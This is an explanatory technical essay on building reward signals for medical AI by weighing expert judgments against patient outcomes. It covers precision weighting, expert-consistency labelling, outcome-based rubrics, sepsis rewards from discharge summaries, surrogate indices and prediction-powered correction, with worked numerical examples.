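Suppose a developer wants to know by how many percentage points a drug lowers the risk of a stroke. Experts give one estimate and a trial gives another. If the two errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate average gives the trial this weight:

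weight on outcomes = expert error variance / (expert error variance + outcome error variance)

An expert estimate and a trial result can be combined in a weighted average. The trial's weight is the square of the experts' typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors, and the experts' estimate gets the remaining weight. Suppose the experts' typical error is 3 percentage points and about 10% of patients have a stroke. In a trial with n people in each group, the typical error of the measured difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n). With 200 people in each group, that is also 3 points, so the trial gets a weight of 3²/(3² + 3²), or 0.5. With 2,000 in each group, the error falls to 0.95 points and the trial's weight rises to 0.91. If the experts expect the drug to prevent four strokes per 100 patients and the trial shows no difference, the combined estimate is two strokes prevented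 per 100 patients with the smaller trial and about 0.4 with the larger one.

Hospital records can supply far more patients than a trial, but they may be confounded, and adding more patients does not reduce confounding. The table shows how the weight changes if confounding adds a typical error of 3 points.

| People in each group | Weight on a randomised trial | Weight on records with confounding |
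|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

In this example, the experts should keep at least half the weight however many records the developer collects.

The developer also has to know how large the experts' errors are, which can be estimated from their past forecasts but not from how much they agree. If earlier forecasts typically missed the results of large trials by 3.1 points, and chance typically moved those results by 0.95 points, the experts' own error was √(3.1² − 0.95²), or about 3 points. If the forecasts were too optimistic on average, the developer should first subtract the average excess from them.

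Averaging also helps less when both sources make the same mistake. For example, surgeons may have formed their opinion by watching the same patients whose results are in the records. If each source has a typical error of 3 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 if the errors were independent.

Precision weighting requires experts to estimate a treatment's effect. A developer can't average a physician's 4-out-of-5 rating of a chatbot's reply with a two-point reduction in strokes. Most reward models learn from ratings, comparisons or records of what doctors did, so researchers have tried other ways to combine these with outcomes.

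### Trusting experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, proposed learning from experts in cases where they consistently make the same decision, and from outcomes in other cases. They tested this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports a social worker should investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether the child will be taken into care. But the call workers are looking for any child at risk, and a model that predicts only removals may give low scores to children whom the county could help without separating the family.

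Only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers had to infer whether others would have agreed. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the family's records. If it gives a probability of at least 95% that workers would investigate a call, they appear to be consistent about calls of that kind.
2. Check whether the prediction depends on just one or two workers. Someone on the night shift, for instance, might have handled nearly all the calls of one kind.
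3. Keep the case if no single worker has more than a negligible influence on the prediction. Otherwise, keep it only if the influence is spread over several workers and at least 80% of it favours the predicted decision.
4. Train the final model, using the worker's decision as the correct answer for the cases kept and the recorded outcome for all the others.

The second step uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one person's decisions counted slightly more. For worker h,

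influence of h = (1 / number of calls h assessed) × (change in predicted probability / small extra weight on h's decisions).

The researchers can calculate this from the fitted model, without retraining it for each worker.

The researchers used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014 and looked at the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest. The model trained on removals was good at finding cases that ended in removal, but it failed to prioritise those in which the social worker confirmed the report or the county offered the family services. A model trained only on the call workers' decisions was good at finding confirmed reports and families offered services, but not removals. The combined model was considerably better than the first at finding confirmed reports and families offered services, and remained good at finding removals. When the researchers loosened the test of consistency,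 so that more of the workers' decisions counted, the combined model improved on confirmed reports and services but got worse on removals.

These results show that the call workers knew something about risk that the data on removals did not capture. But confirming a report and offering services are also professional decisions. A social worker may respond to the same features of a family as the call worker did, whether or not those features put the child in danger. Selective labels also limited the researchers' comparison of the models to calls that someone had chosen to investigate.

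They had the right answers in a set of simulations, which used emergency patients' vital signs and 20 imaginary experts who decided which patients needed priority. The table shows how often each model scored a patient who needed priority above one who did not, which guessing would do half the time (0.5).

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
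| Accurate about some patients, guess about others | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Accurate about some patients, usually wrong about others | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method worked well even when experts were often wrong, because their decisions about the patients they misjudged varied, and it ignored inconsistent decisions. When every expert made the same mistake every time, the method accepted the mistake because it was consistent, and the combined model did much worse than the one trained on outcomes alone.

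De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes experts' consistency indicates correctness, and that the records cannot test this assumption. They suggest checking whether the experts' decisions change how often the model selects people from different groups, and treating such a change as a warning sign. When all the simulated experts turned away women, the gap between women's and men's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased simulations. But this check would miss a mistaken belief about a treatment if it affected everyone equally.

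If nearly every surgeon operates on worn menisci, the method would treat the surgeons' decisions as correct and ignore those patients' outcomes. Precision weighting would instead give most of the weight to a large trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that their combined labels are at least as good as the outcomes if, in cases where experts are consistent, their judgments match the real goal at least as often as the recorded outcome does. This condition is plausible when the outcome leaves out part of the goal, as removals do, but much less plausible when a good trial has measured what patients care about and experts disagree with its results.

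### Rubrics written from later events

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used later events to write the rubric itself. They took records of hospital stays from a public database and cut each one at a random moment. A language model given the whole record wrote a question about what to do at that moment, an answer supported by at least one later event, and a rubric. The model in training was given only the part of the record before the cut. For example, the question might be whether a patient's kidney function called for a different dose of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the later record would show whether the doctors changed it.

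The score used the same formula as HealthBench. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO and then blended the changes into the original model. They tested it on 7,927 other hospital stays, with these results out of 100:

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 75.3 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 91.6 |
| After training on the reward | 78.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
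| After blending | 84.9 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5 | 77.8 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 93.8 |

The final model beat GPT-5 by seven points, but most of its gain came from the blending rather than the training alone. Its answers also averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and longer answers can more easily meet criteria for completeness.

Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared answers without knowing which model had written them. The surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons on spine cases, and the family doctors preferred it in 48.0% of comparisons on obesity cases. A partner hospital has used the system to draft patient notes for more than six months. Nagar and colleagues report how much text it has processed but don't report how patients fared.

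Nagar and colleagues describe the reward as anchored in "true causal outcomes", but for treatment questions it mostly tracks what the doctors did next. They excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years so that the remaining records would show successful care, but this does not identify which treatments caused the success.

Suppose 1,000 similar patients have a disease. Doctors give treatment A to 900 of them, of whom 80% survive, and treatment B to the other 100, of whom 90% survive. There are then 720 survivors who had A and 90 who had B:

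720 / (720 + 90) = 89%

If a rubric rewards the treatment that each survivor received, it will favour A in 89% of cases. Training will teach the model to recommend A, even though B saves a larger share of the patients who receive it. Using every patient's record would have given 90%, so excluding the patients who died made almost no difference. Most survivors would have had B only if its survival rate were more than nine times A's.

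The reward reflects the share of survivors who had each treatment, but the developer needs to know the share of patients who survived after each one. Confounding doesn't cause this error, since the result would be the same if doctors had chosen between the treatments at random in these proportions.

The pattern of gains also suggests that the model learned doctors' habits. Its lead over GPT-5 was largest on questions about procedures (8.0 points) and responding to uncertainty (7.6), and smallest on diagnosis (2.7). Nagar and colleagues point out that the right answers in the first two categories depend most directly on what the medical team did next.

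Later events are more useful when they reveal a fact about the patient. For example, a blood test taken before the cut might later show an infection that nobody suspected. A rubric written from that result could reward a model for suggesting the infection, which a panel of doctors judging at the time might have marked down. A developer could keep criteria based on such facts and remove those that only record which treatment the doctors chose.

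### Rewards from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) presented CN-PR, a method that builds a reward for sepsis care from the summaries doctors write when patients leave hospital. They objected that a reward based only on survival treats all survivors alike, although one may recover fully and another may need dialysis for life.

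A language model read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

- **1:** rapid death that different care might have prevented
- **2:** death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- **3:** survival with severe lasting problems or close to death
- **4:** partial recovery
- **5:** good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and they agreed with the model almost as closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect) as they agreed with one another (0.92).

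Tan and colleagues then compared stays in pairs and fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, as developers do for pairs of chatbot answers. The reward model scored each four-hour block from the patient's condition and the doses of fluids and vasopressors. The total for a stay was the sum of its blocks, and fitting made the better stay's total higher. Each pair counted according to

weight = difference in scores × relevance of first summary × relevance of second summary.

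If one stay scored 5 and another scored 2, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the pair would have a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair one point apart, with both ratings at 0.5, would have a weight of 0.25. Nobody judged the individual doses, so the reward model had to infer their value from which doses tended to appear in the better stays.

The resulting reward was more closely related to recovery than a reward based only on survival, and slightly less closely related to death:

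| Correlation of the total reward with | Survival-only reward | CN-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Patient's condition at discharge, judged by destination | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Death in hospital | −0.64 | −0.57 |

The researchers used 25,370 intensive-care stays to train and test systems that choose doses. Patients whose doctors gave doses closer to the CN-PR system's choices had more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner, after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences in illness. These links were stronger than for systems trained on other rewards, but the link with survival was about the same across systems. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

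Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these associations do not show that the system's doses would help. The AI Clinician had similar support from old records, and later work showed how misleading such support can be. CN-PR recommends little treatment for less severely ill patients, and a day counts as free of organ support only if the patient needs no vasopressors. Patients who never needed much treatment will therefore tend both to be treated as CN-PR recommends and to do well on this measure. A system that chose doses at random showed no consistent link with outcomes, which is reassuring, but one that always gave low doses would have been a stricter comparison.

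The summaries contain expert judgment as well as outcomes. The clinicians who write them already know how the patient fared, and may describe a death as inevitable or credit a recovery to their own treatment. The scale adds a value judgment, because it ranks death after a long decline above a rapid death, although some patients would prefer a rapid death.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

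CLR-voyance and CN-PR use old records, in which the results are already known. A developer who tests new advice may have to wait years for results. The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines several early measurements into a prediction of the later outcome. The index is

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

where S stands for the early results, X for the patient's characteristics before treatment, and Y for the late outcome. Researchers estimate the index from older records that contain both early and late results. They then calculate it for everyone in a new trial and compare the average between the two groups.

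Suppose older records show the average pain a year later, on a 100-point scale, for knee patients in three conditions at six weeks. A new trial then compares an exercise programme and a steroid injection with usual care:

| Condition at six weeks | Average pain after a year | Usual care | Exercise | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pain, walking normally | 20 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Little pain, not walking normally | 40 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
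| Much pain | 50 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| **Predicted average pain after a year** | | **38** | **32** | **38** |

After six weeks, 80% of people in each of the exercise and injection groups have little pain, so a reward based on early pain would score the two treatments equally. The index scores exercise higher because the index also includes walking.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

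- Nothing unrecorded affects both who received the treatment in the new study and how they did. Random assignment ensures this.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results in the index. This is Prentice's condition for a surrogate, applied to several measurements together.
- People with the same early results and characteristics have the same average late outcome in the new study as in the older records.

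Adding more early measurements makes the second assumption more plausible but may not be enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unrecorded factor may affect both early and late results. For example, motivated patients may start walking sooner and also keep exercising all year. The older records would then exaggerate how much early walking reduces later pain, and a treatment that only got people walking sooner would look better than it was.

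A chatbot's training could also break the third assumption in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), which is that the relationship between early and late results stays the same in the new study. If a chatbot learns to encourage reports of little pain at six weeks, those reports will no longer predict later results as they did in the older records. The developer would have to follow some people for the full year to find out whether this had happened.

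Experts can choose which early measurements to include, and a doctor's own assessment at six weeks could be one of them. The developer could then use the older records to estimate how much that assessment adds to the prediction, instead of deciding in advance how far to trust it.

### Correcting many expert labels with a few outcomes

Sometimes a developer can get expert judgments about thousands of people but outcomes for only a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use the outcomes to correct the rest. They wrote about predictions from machine-learning systems, but the same calculation works for predictions from doctors:

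corrected average = average prediction for everyone − average of (prediction − outcome) among those followed up

Suppose doctors predict how much pain 10,000 patients will have after a year, and their predictions average 25 points. The developer follows up 400 other patients whose outcomes the doctors also predicted, and finds that those predictions were 5 points too low on average. Adding 5 points to the original average gives a corrected average of 30 points.

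This estimate is right on average even if the doctors are badly biased. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of prediction errors / 400 + variance of predictions / 10,000).

If patients' pain has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 400 outcomes alone would give a margin of error of 1.96 points. If the doctors' predictions explain 75% of the variation in pain, adding them would cut the margin to 1.04, about the same as following up 1,400 patients. But the standard X-ray grade explained only 10% of the variation in knee pain. With predictions of that quality, the margin would be 1.86, and thousands of predictions would reduce it only as much as about 40 extra outcomes.

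Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable number, λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is still right on average for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the outcomes alone.

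The basic method assumes that the patients followed up resemble the rest. In the first Penda study, the patients who answered the follow-up call may have differed from those who didn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to handle some differences between the groups, but the developer has to know what kind of difference to expect. The method also estimates an average outcome, not a treatment effect. To compare two treatments, the developer would need to assign them at random and correct the predictions for each treatment group separately.

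Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, have applied this idea to training reward models, and to training language models directly with GRPO and another method. They had many cheap labels from a language model and a few trusted ones from people. Removing all the bias from the cheap labels leaves the result dependent on the few trusted ones, so adding more cheap labels eventually stops helping. *ABC-Align* accepts some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight on the trusted ones is

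a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias of the cheap labels, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance in the trusted labels that the cheap ones can't explain. This is precision weighting again, with the bias of the cheap labels in place of the experts' error.

In the example of the 10,000 patients, B is 5 points. If the doctors' predictions explain 10% of the variation, S is 360. With 400 outcomes, the weight is 0.97, so the developer should correct almost all of the doctors' bias. With 10 outcomes, the weight falls to 0.41, because a correction based on so few patients could be badly wrong. In practice, the developer has to estimate B from the same few outcomes. *ABC-Align* updates its estimates as training proceeds.

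The method did better than earlier ones when human labels were scarce, in experiments with models as large as a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It was designed for trusted labels such as people's preferences, so these results don't show how well patients' outcomes would correct doctors' labels.

For a chatbot, the correction also has to differ between kinds of advice. GRPO uses only relative scores, so lowering every score by 5 points would change nothing. The developer needs to know, for example, whether doctors overrate surgery more than exercise. If the 400 outcomes cover 40 kinds of advice, there are only 10 for each, and the correction for any one kind will be weak.

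### Giving different questions to different judges

A developer could also divide the criteria in a rubric by what kind of evidence can settle them. Outcomes would decide claims about how well a treatment works, while experts would judge communication, set safety limits and decide whether the advice suits the person. For the woman with the worn meniscus, the division might look like this:

| What the reply should do | How to decide what earns points |
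|---|---|
| State correctly how much the operation helps | Trial results, with experts' estimates counting more where trials are small |
| Find out whether the trial applies to her | Experts, who know that a truly locked knee is a different problem |
| Tell her when to seek urgent care | Experts, who set a limit that the reply must not cross |
| Explain the choice clearly and kindly | Experts, with checks on whether patients understood |

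Some criteria would need splitting first. "Recommends surgery if exercises have failed" combines a claim that surgery works with a judgment about which patients should have it. If surgeons score the whole criterion, the reward will reflect their belief in the operation as well as their knowledge of the patient. The claim about effectiveness should have its own criterion, which could cite a guideline or trial, as critics of HealthBench have proposed.

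Experts can judge communication as soon as they read a reply. In the *CLR-voyance* study, physicians reviewed machine-written rubrics for 230 cases. All their changes to the criteria concerned clinical content, not communication or following instructions. This suggests that they found the communication criteria acceptable, though it doesn't show that patients would understand the replies. A developer can test that quickly by asking patients to explain the advice in their own words.

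Whether advice suits a patient also depends on where they are treated. The orthopaedic surgeons in that study wanted the model to list every possibility, and one thought missing something would be negligent. The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests, because their resources were limited. Averaging the two groups' ratings would produce a reward that suited neither. The developer could instead let each clinic choose how thorough the answers should be, while using the same estimate of how well a treatment works for every clinic.

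Safety limits can't always wait for outcomes. If a drug combination kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people taking it has an 82% chance of seeing no such death. A pharmacist who understands how the drugs interact may be able to warn against the combination without waiting for deaths. The developer should also keep such limits separate from the other points, so that extra advice can't make up for a dangerous omission:

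reward = 0 if the reply crosses a safety limit; otherwise, the weighted sum of its scores for effectiveness, fit and communication.

This lets a mistaken safety limit rule out good advice. If a reward had treated the old advice to avoid peanuts as a limit, every reply recommending them for high-risk babies would have scored zero. Experts should be able to set a limit before there is outcome data, but the developer needs a way to test it safely and remove it if a good trial shows that it does harm.
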